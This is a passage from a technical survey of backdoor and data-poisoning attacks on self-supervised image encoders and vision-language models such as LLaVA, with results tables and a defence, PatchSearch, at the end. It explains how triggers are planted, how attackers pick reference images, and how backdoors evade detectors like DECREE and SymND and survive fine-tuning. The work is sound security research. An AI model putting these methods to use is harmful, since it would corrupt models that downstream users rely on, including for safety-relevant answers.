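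A classifier can also label triggered images differently from the reference image because BadEncoder matches only the directions of their embeddings, not their lengths. Suppose the classifier adds an offset of 0.3 to the other class's score. The reference image, with its embedding at (0.8, 0.6), then scores 0.8 for the target class and 0.9 for the other class. A triggered image whose embedding is at (1.6, 1.2), in the same direction, scores 1.6 for the target class and 1.5 for the other. Tao and colleagues found unusually large numbers in BadEncoder's triggered embeddings, so offsets probably matter less for triggered images than for the reference image.

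Attackers who can only poison data get less uniform results. In the mixture model of Li and colleagues, a triggered picture from the other class would be at (α, 1 − α), where α is the weight the encoder gives the trigger. The probe assigns the picture to the target class only if α is above 0.5, and α can differ from picture to picture. This may partly explain why poisoning often has moderate success rates, while fine-tuning with a single reference image tends either to succeed almost completely or to fail.

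### Three photographs of trucks

Jia and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference image matters. They used BadEncoder to backdoor a CIFAR-10 encoder three times, each with a different photograph of a truck from the internet, and once with all three. With the clean encoder, the downstream STL-10 classifier was 76.1% accurate and labelled 10.4% of triggered images as trucks.

| Reference image | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
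|---|---|---|
| First truck | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Second truck | 76.1% | 11.6% |
| Third truck | 75.6% | 0.2% |
| All three | 75.3% | 99.2% |

The downstream classifier recognised the first photograph as a truck but not the other two. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same in every case, so it does not indicate which attack worked.

The third photograph's result is the best evidence for the inheritance argument. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, 800 of which show trucks, so a classifier that recognised trucks and ignored the trigger would label about 10% of the triggered images as trucks. The classifier labelled only 0.2% as trucks, about 18 images, so nearly all the real trucks lost their label when they carried the trigger. The trigger must have moved them towards some other class, which Jia and colleagues don't identify. The second photograph's result is harder to interpret, because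 most of the 11.6% could be real trucks that kept their label.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one of the reference images. Their loss doesn't guarantee this, because it maximises the sum of a triggered image's similarities to all the reference images. If the reference embeddings stay fixed, the best direction for the triggered embedding is the sum of their directions.

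If a probe has three classes with weights (1, 0, 0) for the target, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then reference images at (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) add up to (2.0, 1.4, 0.8), which the probe assigns to the target class even though it misclassifies two of the three images. If both misclassified images are at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sum is (2.0, 2.2, 0) and the attack fails. Several reference images therefore help when the probe misclassifies them as different classes, but not necessarily when it misclassifies most of them as the same one. The three trucks are a single test, so they can't show how often the attack would fail.

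BadEncoder's main reported success rates depend on the classifier recognising the reference image, which it did for only one in three truck images here. Only two of Xue and Lou's ten tabby photographs worked well as reference images. An attacker who picks a photograph at random is therefore more likely to fail than succeed.

An attacker can improve these odds without access to the user's classifier. The attacker could collect public pictures of the classes that the task is likely to include, train a classifier on the clean encoder, and choose a photograph that this classifier assigns to the target class by a wide margin. This follows from the argument above, but Jia and colleagues did not test how well a photograph chosen this way works with a classifier trained on different pictures.

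The argument also implies that the reference image need not show the target class, as long as the classifier assigns it to that class. Some attackers don't use a target class. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), the attacker makes triggered images resemble one chosen image, because the encoder feeds a model that has no fixed list of classes.

CorruptEncoder, the poisoning attack that uses three cut-out objects, also relies on the classifier recognising them. Zhang and colleagues found that its success rate rose with the number of reference images, which they attribute to the classifier being more likely to recognise some of them. When they removed every random alteration except cropping from the encoder's training, accuracy with a clean encoder fell from 60.8% to 44.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 69.3%. They explain the lower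 success rate by saying that a less accurate classifier misclassifies more of the reference objects. This evidence is indirect, because the change also altered the training that plants the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the attack may fail when the three objects mainly show features that several classes share. CorruptEncoder+ reduces this risk by tying the objects to more pictures of their class. An attacker who patches hundreds of pictures of the target class, as in SSL-Backdoor, depends much less on any one of them.

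### What more labels do

In the SSL-Backdoor experiments, a larger labelled dataset strengthened the backdoor. Saha and colleagues trained linear probes on 1% of the ImageNet-100 labels, about 13 images per class, and on 10%, about 130 per class, using the same encoders and the same ten pairs of target class and patch. The table gives the averages for backdoored encoders.

| | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
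|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, 1% of labels | 461 | 1,442 | 830 |
| False positives, 10% of labels | 606 | 1,872 | 1,491 |
| Attack success rate, 1% of labels | 9% | 29% | 17% |
| Attack success rate, 10% of labels | 12% | 38% | 30% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, 1% of labels | 50.1% | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, 10% of labels | 61.6% | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on triggered images, 1% of labels | 42.5% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
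| Accuracy on triggered images, 10% of labels | 51.0% | 40.2% | 40.6% |

With BYOL, training the classifier on ten times as many labels raised its accuracy by 11 points on ordinary images but by only about one point on triggered images.

Adding labels does not seem to increase false positives in general. With clean encoders, the patch caused at most 23 false positives at either label budget for MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF. For RotNet and Jigsaw, on which the attack doesn't work, the number fell when the probe had more labels.

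Classes varied widely around the averages. False positives rose for 23 of the 30 combinations of method and target class and fell for the other seven. With MoCo v2, the count for Rottweiler rose from 458 to 1,310, which accounts for more than half of that method's net increase. With MSF, the count for goose rose from 607 to 3,379, while with BYOL the count for ambulance fell from 916 to 429.

Saha and colleagues don't explain the increase. One possible reason is that 13 images per class are too few to place the boundaries between similar classes well. When the trigger moves images close to the Rottweilers, a probe trained on so few might assign them to a neighbouring class, and a better probe would assign more of them to Rottweiler. The results for MSF with Rottweiler as the target fit this account. With 1% of the labels, the trigger made the probe misclassify many images, but only 14 of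 them as Rottweiler. With 10%, that number rose to 382.

On this explanation, a larger label budget could also hurt an attacker, because a better-trained probe might reject a reference image that a poorly trained one accepts. The BadEncoder experiments can't settle this, since Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers on each dataset's full set of labelled training images, from 5,000 for STL-10 to 73,257 for SVHN. Their success rates do show that thousands of correct labels don't protect a user whose classifier recognises the reference image.

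### Linear probes and small multilayer classifiers

The papers use different kinds of downstream classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, as did Saha and colleagues except on masked autoencoders. Jia and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), a paper on training clean models from poisoned encoders, uses a classifier of three linear layers for encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, DRUPE, SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and CorruptEncoder.

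Nonlinear classifiers can inherit the trigger too, because any classifier that receives only the embedding must give images with the same embedding the same class. If the attack gives a triggered frog and a triggered ship identical embeddings, no classifier on the frozen encoder can tell them apart. If the embeddings of triggered images are only close to those of the target class, a multilayer classifier could draw a tighter boundary around the real members of that class and exclude some triggered images, so the type of classifier could matter for weaker attacks.

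Using a true linear probe makes almost no difference for BadEncoder. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* uses such probes on publicly available backdoored encoders, so its results can be compared with the original ones. All the figures are for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, without any defence.

| Downstream task | Success rate, two hidden layers | Success rate, linear probe | Accuracy, two hidden layers | Accuracy, linear probe |
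|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 98.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| SVHN | 99.1% | 98.7% | 69.3% | 63.1% |

The linear probe is six points less accurate on SVHN, but its attack success rate is nearly the same. The size of the multilayer classifier also mattered little. When Jia and colleagues shrank its hidden layers to 128 and 64 units, the success rate on STL-10 was 99.9%. Training the classifier with a learning rate ten times as high had the largest effect, lowering the success rate to 94.0%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 77%, so a user would have no reason to prefer one learning rate over the other.

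These comparisons all involve an attack that makes the encoder map triggered images to almost the same point. The choice of classifier is more likely to matter for data poisoning, but the experiments above don't compare a linear probe with a multilayer classifier on the same poisoned encoder. Some of the disagreement between papers about how often poisoning attacks succeed could therefore come from the classifier, although differences in training are at least as likely a cause.

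### Several triggers in one encoder

An attacker can plant several triggers in one encoder, each linked to its own class. In BadEncoder, the attacker chooses a trigger and at least one reference image for each pair of task and target class. The first loss sums over these pairs and matches each trigger only to its own reference images.

Jia and colleagues attacked three STL-10 classes at once, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger for "airplane", a green square in the upper left for "truck" and a purple square in the centre for "horse". The attacks succeeded 99.7%, 100.0% and 99.9% of the time, respectively, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only half a percentage point, to 75.6%.

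They then attacked three tasks at once, again with three differently coloured squares.

| Downstream task | Success rate, attacked alone | Success rate, attacked together | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy, attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (priority sign) | 98.6% | 93.4% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| SVHN (digit one) | 99.1% | 100.0% | 58.5% | 69.7% |
| STL-10 (truck) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% |

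Only the traffic-sign task got worse, by about five points. Poisoning can also plant several triggers. Zhang and colleagues used CorruptEncoder to attack three classes at once, then three tasks at once, and report that both attacks succeeded. Neither paper tried more than three, so these experiments don't show how many triggers an encoder can hold before they interfere with one another.

One trigger can also affect several tasks. CorruptEncoder's trigger affected classifiers for three sets of ImageNet classes, all including the target class. The sets contained similar photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how the trigger would carry over to tasks with other kinds of images.

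*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* tests more varied tasks with CLIP. The attacker plants a single backdoor in CLIP's image encoder, with "truck" as the target. One downstream dataset, STL-10, has a truck class. The other two, Food101 and VOC2007 (everyday scenes and objects), don't, so the researchers added truck pictures from STL-10 to their training sets for the linear probes. The attack still worked, although the attacker had not prepared it for either dataset. A user sorting food would have little reason to include trucks, but the experiment shows that the attack can work even when the other classes are unrelated to the target.

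### When the target has close relatives

The two-class example is too simple for tasks with many similar classes. Suppose "Rottweiler" has the weights (1, 0), "Doberman" has (0.95, 0.31), and "railway platform" has (0, 1). The two dogs' weights are about 18 degrees apart, so the boundary between them is only 9 degrees from the Rottweiler direction. A triggered embedding at (0.98, 0.17), which is 10 degrees off the Rottweiler direction toward Doberman, scores about 0.98 for Rottweiler, slightly more for Doberman, and only 0.17 for railway platform. The attack counts as a failure because its target was Rottweiler, but the classifier still labels an image of a railway platform as a dog.

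Saha and colleagues saw this in their Rottweiler attack on the full ImageNet, which has many dog breeds. The five most common wrong predictions for triggered images were Doberman, Staffordshire bull terrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler, all dogs.

The success rate leaves out much of the damage to accuracy. The probe classified 25.1% of triggered images correctly with the clean encoder and 19.5% with the backdoored one, a gap of about 2,800 of the 50,000 validation images. Rottweiler received only 1,013 false positives, so at least about 1,800 of the newly misclassified images must have gone to other classes. Accuracy on ordinary images differed by only 0.3 points between the encoders, so chance variation explains little of the gap.

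An attacker may not care which breed the classifier predicts. If the user's classifier had one class for all dogs, every triggered image assigned to any of the five breeds would count as a success. Saha and colleagues did not train a classifier with such broad classes, but they tested an attack aimed at a broad concept. For each of ten kinds of cat, from Persian cat to jaguar, they patched a tenth of the images, so the total number of patched images was about the same as in the Rottweiler attack.

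Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. Egyptian cat had the most, with 1,538, followed by tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. Egyptian cat received more triggered images than Rottweiler had, although only about 130 of the patched pictures showed Egyptian cats. Patched pictures of one kind of cat may therefore strengthen the trigger's link to the others.

The comparison is rough, because success varied greatly between target classes in the smaller experiments. Saha and colleagues also don't report how many false positives these classes had with a clean encoder. The other five classes in the top ten were not cats, so a classifier with a single cat class would still avoid part of the effect.

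### Tasks that lack the target class

Most users of a published encoder will have tasks that don't include the attacker's target class. For these tasks, Jia and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary images but not how the classifiers labeled triggered ones.

A trigger inherited from the encoder should affect a classifier even when none of its classes match the attacker's target, because the classifier must assign every image to one of its classes. If triggered images have the embedding of a truck photograph, a classifier for ten kinds of food will assign them all to whichever food scores highest for that photograph. If the ten foods are equally common, accuracy on triggered images would fall to about 10%. The attacker would not have chosen the food, so this would be sabotage rather than a targeted attack.

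The third truck photograph comes closest to a direct test. The STL-10 classifier did not recognise it as a truck, yet adding the trigger to real truck images made the classifier mislabel nearly all of them. This shows that a trigger can override an image's content even when the classifier doesn't assign the reference image to the intended class, but not that all the triggered images ended up in one place.

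A low Neural Cleanse score is poor evidence that a classifier has not inherited the trigger. Neural Cleanse should flag any classifier that assigns every triggered image to one class, whatever its task. It flagged neither of the two classifiers that Feng and colleagues built for tasks the attacker didn't choose, which seems to suggest that those classifiers don't assign every triggered image to one class. But Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor in all three classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested, scoring them 1.25 to 1.94 against a detection threshold of 2, although the attack success rates were above 98%.

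After publishing the encoder, an attacker could turn sabotage into a targeted attack by training a classifier on public pictures for the new task and checking which class it assigns to the reference image. That class would be the trigger's predicted target. The prediction would be reliable only if the classifier chose that class by a wide margin. If the reference image were near a boundary, another user's classifier, trained on different pictures, might put it and all the triggered images in another class.

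## Zero-shot classifiers, fine-tuned models and vision-language models

CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, so users can classify images without training a classifier, by comparing image embeddings with the embeddings of the class names. Other users fine-tune the whole encoder or connect it to a language model. The argument that a probe on a frozen encoder inherits the trigger from the embeddings applies with little change to zero-shot classifiers and language models, but not to fine-tuned encoders.

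### Classifying by class names

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled images. The user writes a sentence s_k for each class k, such as "A photo of a truck", and runs it through the text encoder g. The classifier assigns an image x to the class with the highest score

$$\cos\big(f'(x),\, g(s_k)\big)$$

A zero-shot classifier works like a linear probe whose weights come from sentences instead of training, with no offsets. BadEncoder edits only the image encoder, so the text embeddings don't change. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a triggered image always gets the same class as the reference image if their embeddings point in the same direction. An attacker can also test a reference photograph in advance by guessing the class names and encoding them with the public text encoder.

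Jia and colleagues tested BadEncoder on zero-shot classifiers built from CLIP, with one reference image per task.

| Task (target class) | Baseline | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (truck) | 10.1% | 99.96% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| GTSRB (stop sign) | 2.0% | 99.8% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| SVHN (digit zero) | 53.6% | 100% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

Only the STL-10 classifier was accurate enough to use. The traffic-sign classifier was right 30% of the time and the digit classifier 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Classifiers trained with labels on the same encoder reached 82% and 71%, respectively. On SVHN, the digit dataset, the clean classifier already labelled more than half of the triggered images as zeros, so the backdoor raised the attack success rate by about 46 points, compared with about 98 on the traffic signs.

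The attack lowered the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ordinary STL-10 images by 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 points for a trained classifier. This may be because a trained classifier can adjust to small shifts in the image embeddings, while the zero-shot classifier's sentence embeddings stay fixed.

### What fine-tuning does to the trigger

A user with enough labelled images can train the encoder along with the classifier. Each training step then changes the encoder's weights θ, which also shifts the embedding of a triggered image x ⊕ e by approximately

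$$\Delta f'(x\oplus e) \approx -\eta\, J(x\oplus e)\sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i)$$

Here η is the step size, the sum runs over the user's clean images, and ℓ is the classification loss. J(x ⊕ e) is a table of how much each number in the triggered embedding changes per small change in each weight. This shift is zero if the encoder is frozen.

The fine-tuning loss includes no triggered images, so it does not directly push the model to remove the backdoor or keep it. If the weights that respond to the trigger also matter for the user's images, training will change them. Training on the labels also moves the embeddings of real trucks closer together, and the triggered images that used to lie among them may not move with them. The backdoor may survive if the trigger depends on weights that clean images hardly use.

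SSL-Backdoor's low success rate on masked autoencoders can't show which of these happens, because Saha and colleagues changed both the training method and the way they built the classifier. Tejankar and colleagues' MoCo-v3 counts are more useful. Fine-tuning left 686 false positives, compared with 1,709 in their main experiment. It seems to have weakened the backdoor without removing it, although the two counts may not cover the same target classes. DRUPE's success rate also fell by about half when Tao and colleagues trained the whole network.

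### An attack designed to survive fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues compared several attacks designed to activate when a user fine-tunes the model. In one test, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its layers on clean images from RESISC, a dataset of overhead photographs of 45 kinds of scene. The target class was "parking lot".

| Attack | Success rate in the released model | Success rate after fine-tuning |
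|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% |

Hibernated Backdoor aligns the gradients from clean and triggered images. FAB, first developed for language models, simulates fine-tuning while planting the backdoor. Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide attack has three stages.

1. The attacker collects a small labelled dataset for the kind of task the victim is likely to have and fine-tunes ten copies of the clean model on it. The attacker then searches for one faint pattern, at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, that makes these copies predict the target class but leaves the original model unaffected.
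2. The attacker trains the model on the labelled dataset, adding the pattern to 5% of the images and labelling those as the target class. Two penalties keep the model's outputs and weights close to the originals.
3. The attacker trains the model to stop responding to the pattern, then publishes it.

The third stage uses the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\; 2 + z_T - \max_{k\neq T} z_k\Big)$$

where z_T is the target class's score on a triggered image and z_k is the score of class k. If the target scores 5 and the best other class scores 4, the penalty is 3. It reaches zero once another class leads by 2. The attacker therefore pushes the backdoor just far enough below the surface that the released model passes a test with the trigger.

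The attack needs the pattern from its first stage. Gaussian noise, a wave pattern and Latent Backdoor's trigger could all produce high success rates during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Triggers were unreliable when only one victim was simulated, and simulating more than about five added little.

Learning the victim's task in advance also seems to help. The more accurate the model was on clean RESISC images when the attacker planted the backdoor, the higher the success rate after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on how far T training steps can move the weights from their starting point θ₀:

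$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^T-1\Big)$$

Here γ is the size of the first gradient and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A model that already fits the task may start with a small γ and therefore move less. This would fit the correlation, but the bound doesn't explain why the hidden backdoor comes back, and Jin and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism. Learning the task is also not enough by itself, since Hibernated Backdoor's model reached 68% accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning and the attack still mostly failed.

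### Where the fine-tuning attack stops working

Poison-then-Hide can still work when the attacker's images differ somewhat from the victim's. In one test, the attacker used RESISC and the victim fine-tuned on UC Merced, another set of aerial scenes that includes parking lots. The flip rate, which counts only images that the trigger moves into the target class, was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained without captions. The best earlier targeted attack reached 17.9% for ResNet-50 and under 6% for the other two.

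The earlier attacks did much better on tumour detection in Camelyon17. With ResNet-50, the flip rate was 63.3% for Hibernated Backdoor and 58.3% for FAB, compared with 71.8% for Poison-then-Hide. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably remove these older backdoors, at least on a two-class task.

Poison-then-Hide failed after a larger change in the images. Jin and colleagues used SVHN's house numbers to plant a backdoor for the digit two. The flip rate was 45.2% when the victim also fine-tuned on SVHN, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST model classified 99.4% of ordinary MNIST images correctly, so the fine-tuning had worked.

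The attack also failed when the victim's data contained the original, correctly labeled versions of all 919 images the attacker had poisoned. The flip rate was 99.6% with no overlap and zero with all 919 images present, and it varied greatly between runs when half were present. The amount of clean data mattered less. An attacker with 3,000 images still reached a 55.3% success rate on SVHN after the victim had fine-tuned on about 200 times as many.

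Some users adapt a model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a single run with ResNet-18, LoRA trained 2.5% of the parameters, and the attack success rate was 55.0%.

The comparison left out BadEncoder, so these results don't show how well it would work. The ResNets were trained on labelled images, so the evidence about self-supervised encoders comes from CLIP and DINOv2. The attack was weaker on both in the aerial-scene test.

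Jin and colleagues tested only classification. Object detectors and segmentation models use the encoder's features at many positions, so an attack that matches one embedding per image leaves much of their input uncontrolled. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that extends attacks on self-supervised encoders to object detection, but its own experiments are on clustering.

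### How a language model inherits the trigger

Vision-language models also use features from many positions. In a model such as LLaVA, an image encoder produces a feature vector for each small patch of the picture, a small network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model answers a question using both the picture and the text. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, an encoder trained by masking parts of images. The developers of both models kept the encoder frozen while training the rest.

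*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, presented at CVPR 2025, describes an attack called BadVision. The attacker picks one target image and fine-tunes the encoder until every image containing the trigger has nearly the same features as the target. When a user's picture contains the trigger, the language model describes the target image instead.

Attacking a vision-language model through its image encoder is harder than attacking a classifier, where the triggered image only has to land on the right side of a boundary. The features that a language model receives can contain more than 40,000 numbers, compared with about 512 in a typical embedding for classification, and the attacker wants to control details such as colours and background. Two poisoning attacks on CLIP barely moved the features towards the target image. The larger of the two increases in average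 similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265.

BadVision first keeps the encoder f fixed and searches for a faint pattern Δ, again at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, that already moves images towards the target. This reduces how much the weights have to change later. The attacker then trains a copy f′ on 5,000 unlabelled images x by minimising the sum of BadEncoder's L₂, which preserves the embeddings of ordinary images, and two other losses:

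$$L_e = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus\Delta),\, f(x_{tar})\big)$$

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus\delta),\, f(x\oplus\delta)\big)$$

L_e serves the purpose of both L₀ and L₁ in BadEncoder, because it matches triggered images to the clean encoder's fixed features for the target, x_tar. L_f helps the backdoor evade DECREE. During training, the attacker searches, as DECREE does, for a pattern δ that makes embeddings similar, with a penalty for resembling the real trigger, and trains the encoder to embed images with δ as the clean encoder would.

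DECREE raises an alarm when the pattern it recovers is smaller than 10% of the maximum size. The pattern was 22.0% for the backdoored CLIP and 22.3% for the clean one, so DECREE did not detect the backdoor. When the researchers used random noise for δ instead of searching for it, the figure was 9.3%, just low enough to raise an alarm.

### What BadVision does to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4

The researchers asked the models to caption triggered images and counted the attack as successful if the caption named the main subject of the target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. On 10,000 images from five datasets, BadVision succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. The backdoor also worked in the larger LLaVA-13B without further training, because that model uses the same encoder.

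BadEncoder succeeded about 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4 but only about 2% of the time with LLaVA, where it ruined the encoder even for ordinary images. The researchers suspect that CLIP has too little capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and still work normally. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Jia and colleagues backdoored a CLIP encoder with almost no loss of accuracy when they used a very low learning rate. The two tests also used different CLIP encoders and triggers.

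The table gives scores for a clean encoder on ordinary images and for the BadVision encoder on triggered ones. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions. GQA and VQAv2 scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a named object is in the image. Its score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of objects present that the model confirms.

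| Benchmark | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, triggered | MiniGPT-4, clean | MiniGPT-4, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 6.0 |
| GQA | 62.3 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 25.6 |
| POPE, adversarial | 83.7 | 1.2 | 73.3 | 59.6 |
| POPE, popular | 85.5 | 1.2 | 76.0 | 59.6 |
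| POPE, random | 86.9 | 1.2 | 83.0 | 61.6 |

The paper reports an average relative error of 77.6% for LLaVA over the eight benchmarks. A simple average of the relative drops in the table is about 86%, so the researchers must have calculated their figure differently. The simple average for MiniGPT-4 is about 45%, because its question-answering scores fell much less than its caption scores.

The models' question-answering scores on triggered images don't show that the models still recognise the pictures. More than a third of the GQA and VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers. With the trigger, LLaVA got 54% of those right, close to guessing, and 14.7% of the open questions. On POPE, half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of about 67, higher than MiniGPT-4's score with the trigger.

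With the backdoored encoder, LLaVA's scores on ordinary images fell by 0.1 to 4.7 points, and the largest losses were on captions. A developer might notice a drop of that size if they compared the backdoored encoder directly with the clean one, but probably not otherwise.

The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* gives a driving example. The camera image showed cars stopped at a red light, and the target image appears to have been an open, tree-lined road. LLaVA-13B answered yes when asked whether it was safe to keep going at the same speed.

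An attacker who only wants to cause failures can use an untargeted version, which pushes the features of each triggered image away from those of the same image without the trigger. It also pushes triggered images away from one another so that they don't form a cluster. LLaVA's accuracy on triggered images fell to 0.3% on GQA and 0.5% on VQAv2. Guessing on the yes-or-no questions would give a much higher score, so the model was probably no longer producing valid answers. Some of the published captions are fragments such as "The image." The attack took two hours, and scores on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly, except for a 0.9-point drop on VQAv2.

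The targeted backdoor still succeeded on 94.2% of triggered images after the model was fine-tuned with three passes over 30,000 clean Flickr images. The paper doesn't report the loss or learning rate, so a longer or more aggressive run might weaken the backdoor further. The trigger is more fragile, and the researchers warn that the changes images undergo as they spread online may destroy it.

### Models that sort images into clusters

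Deep contrastive clustering trains an encoder together with a component that assigns each image to one of a fixed number of clusters, and has no downstream classifier. Besides the usual contrastive loss on embeddings, a second contrastive loss makes the cluster assignments agree across views. Zhou and colleagues argue that a patch can exploit both losses, because images that share the patch get similar embeddings, and the second loss then turns that similarity into stable cluster assignments.

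In their main experiments, they gave each class its own coloured patch during training, then tested the model on images carrying the wrong class's patch. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, clustering accuracy on ImageNet-10 was 88.4% for ordinary images and 73.3% for triggered ones; on STL-10 it was 76.5% and 10.4%. A clean model lost at most half a percentage point when they added the patches, so the patches alone don't explain the drop. The 10% ratio is 20 times the 0.5% common in attacks on encoders, and giving each class its own patch requires knowing the classes.

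The lowest accuracies are difficult to interpret. Clustering accuracy normally uses the one-to-one matching of clusters to classes that gives the highest score, so it can't fall below 10% with ten equal classes. Zhou and colleagues report 8.4% on STL-10 at a poisoning ratio of 20%, so they may have kept the matching from the ordinary images. If so, some triggered images may have moved as a group into another class's cluster. Normalised mutual information, which doesn't depend on the matching, was still 43.6 out of 100 on STL-10 at 10% poisoning, compared with 68.5 on ordinary images.

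Training the poisoned ImageNet-10 model to imitate a clean one raised its accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%. This repair has limited use because a defender who already has a clean clustering model could use that model instead.

### Face encoders with eyebrows as the trigger

*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) returns to frozen encoders but uses a change to the face as the trigger instead of a patch. Software locates each face's features, then thickens the eyebrows, reddens the lips, or adds glasses or a beard. The attacker fine-tunes a SimCLR encoder on about 25,000 face photographs, using ten reference images and BadEncoder's three losses.

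A fourth loss makes the embedding of a triggered face change sharply when random noise is added to the image. Some filters flag images whose embeddings hardly change under noise, which is typical of BadEncoder's triggered images. One such filter, SymND, did not reduce the attack's success rate when this loss was used. Without the loss, SymND cut the rate to between 1% and 10% on the tasks where the attack had worked.

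The researchers tested the eyebrow trigger on classifiers for race, emotion and age, built on frozen encoders trained on one of two face datasets, WIKI_CROP or FairFace. The attack succeeded on 97.5% to 99.9% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary faces fell by at most 1.2 points with the WIKI_CROP encoders, but by 6 points for emotion recognition with the FairFace encoders.

In the same emotion test, the version without the fourth loss had a success rate of 0%, although it worked on more than 97% of triggered images in every other test. BadEncoder failed similarly with badly chosen truck photographs, when the classifier assigned the reference image to another class. An attack on a face encoder could fail in the same way, since a classifier that the attacker has never seen may classify a reference photograph chosen for "happiness" as "surprise".

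## Defences for those who collect the data and train the encoder

Someone who trains an encoder on collected images can delete the poisoned images or change the training so that those images do little harm. Users who download the finished encoder can do neither. These defences work only against data poisoning, because an attacker who edits the finished encoder does so after training.

### Why filters for labelled data fail

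Many filters for labelled data look for a class that contains two kinds of image. Activation Clustering splits the embeddings of each class into two groups and treats the class as poisoned if the groups differ greatly in size. Tejankar and colleagues note that this method is impossible without labels. The trainer could use clusters as classes, but poisoned images often fill clusters of their own, which leaves no clean majority to compare them with.

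Adding labels afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Gui and colleagues ran Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10 encoders poisoned with Noisy Alignment, their composite-image attack. The attacked class split into two groups less cleanly than the unpoisoned classes. They also tried SCAn, a statistical test for classes that mix two groups. On CIFAR-10 it identified the attacked class every time, but it flagged only 11.5% of the poisoned images for encoders trained with MoCo v2 and 28.7% for those trained with SimSiam. On ImageNet-100 it never identified the right class. These failures fit the earlier finding that triggered images overlap with the target class under contrastive learning.

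### PatchSearch

PatchSearch, a defence that Tejankar and colleagues presented in 2023, exploits the fact that the trigger covers only about 5% of an image but largely determines its embedding. The defender doesn't need labels, clean data or any knowledge of the trigger.

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images as usual, which also plants the backdoor.
2. Compute the embeddings of all training images and sort them into 1,000 clusters with K-means.
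3. Pick an image and find the region that does most to place it in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image raise a classifier's score, normally needs a trained classifier. Here the cluster centres serve as the classifier's weights. The 60×60-pixel window with the highest values is the candidate trigger.
4. Paste this window onto 1,000 test images that lie close to their own cluster centres and are therefore hard to move. The number that switch to the first image's cluster is its poison score.
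5. Score two random images per cluster, give each cluster the higher score, and drop the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters. Repeat until no clusters are left.
6. Take the 20 highest-scoring windows and paste them onto training images. Train a small classifier to tell these from the untouched images.
7. Delete every image that the classifier flags, then train the final encoder on the rest.

Step 5 avoids scoring most of the images. The rounds score 2,000 images, then 1,500, then 1,125 and so on, for a total of about 8,000, or 6% of ImageNet-100. Step 6 is necessary because the scores alone are unreliable. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image, for some target classes they had to delete many clean images to catch most of the poisoned ones.

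Some of the "untouched" images in the classifier's training data contain the real trigger. The defender therefore leaves out the 10% of images with the highest poison scores, alters the rest heavily, and stops training early.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch against the SSL-Backdoor patch attack. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned images that the defender deletes, and precision is the share of deleted images that were poisoned. The i-CutMix column shows results for a change to training that they tested as an alternative.

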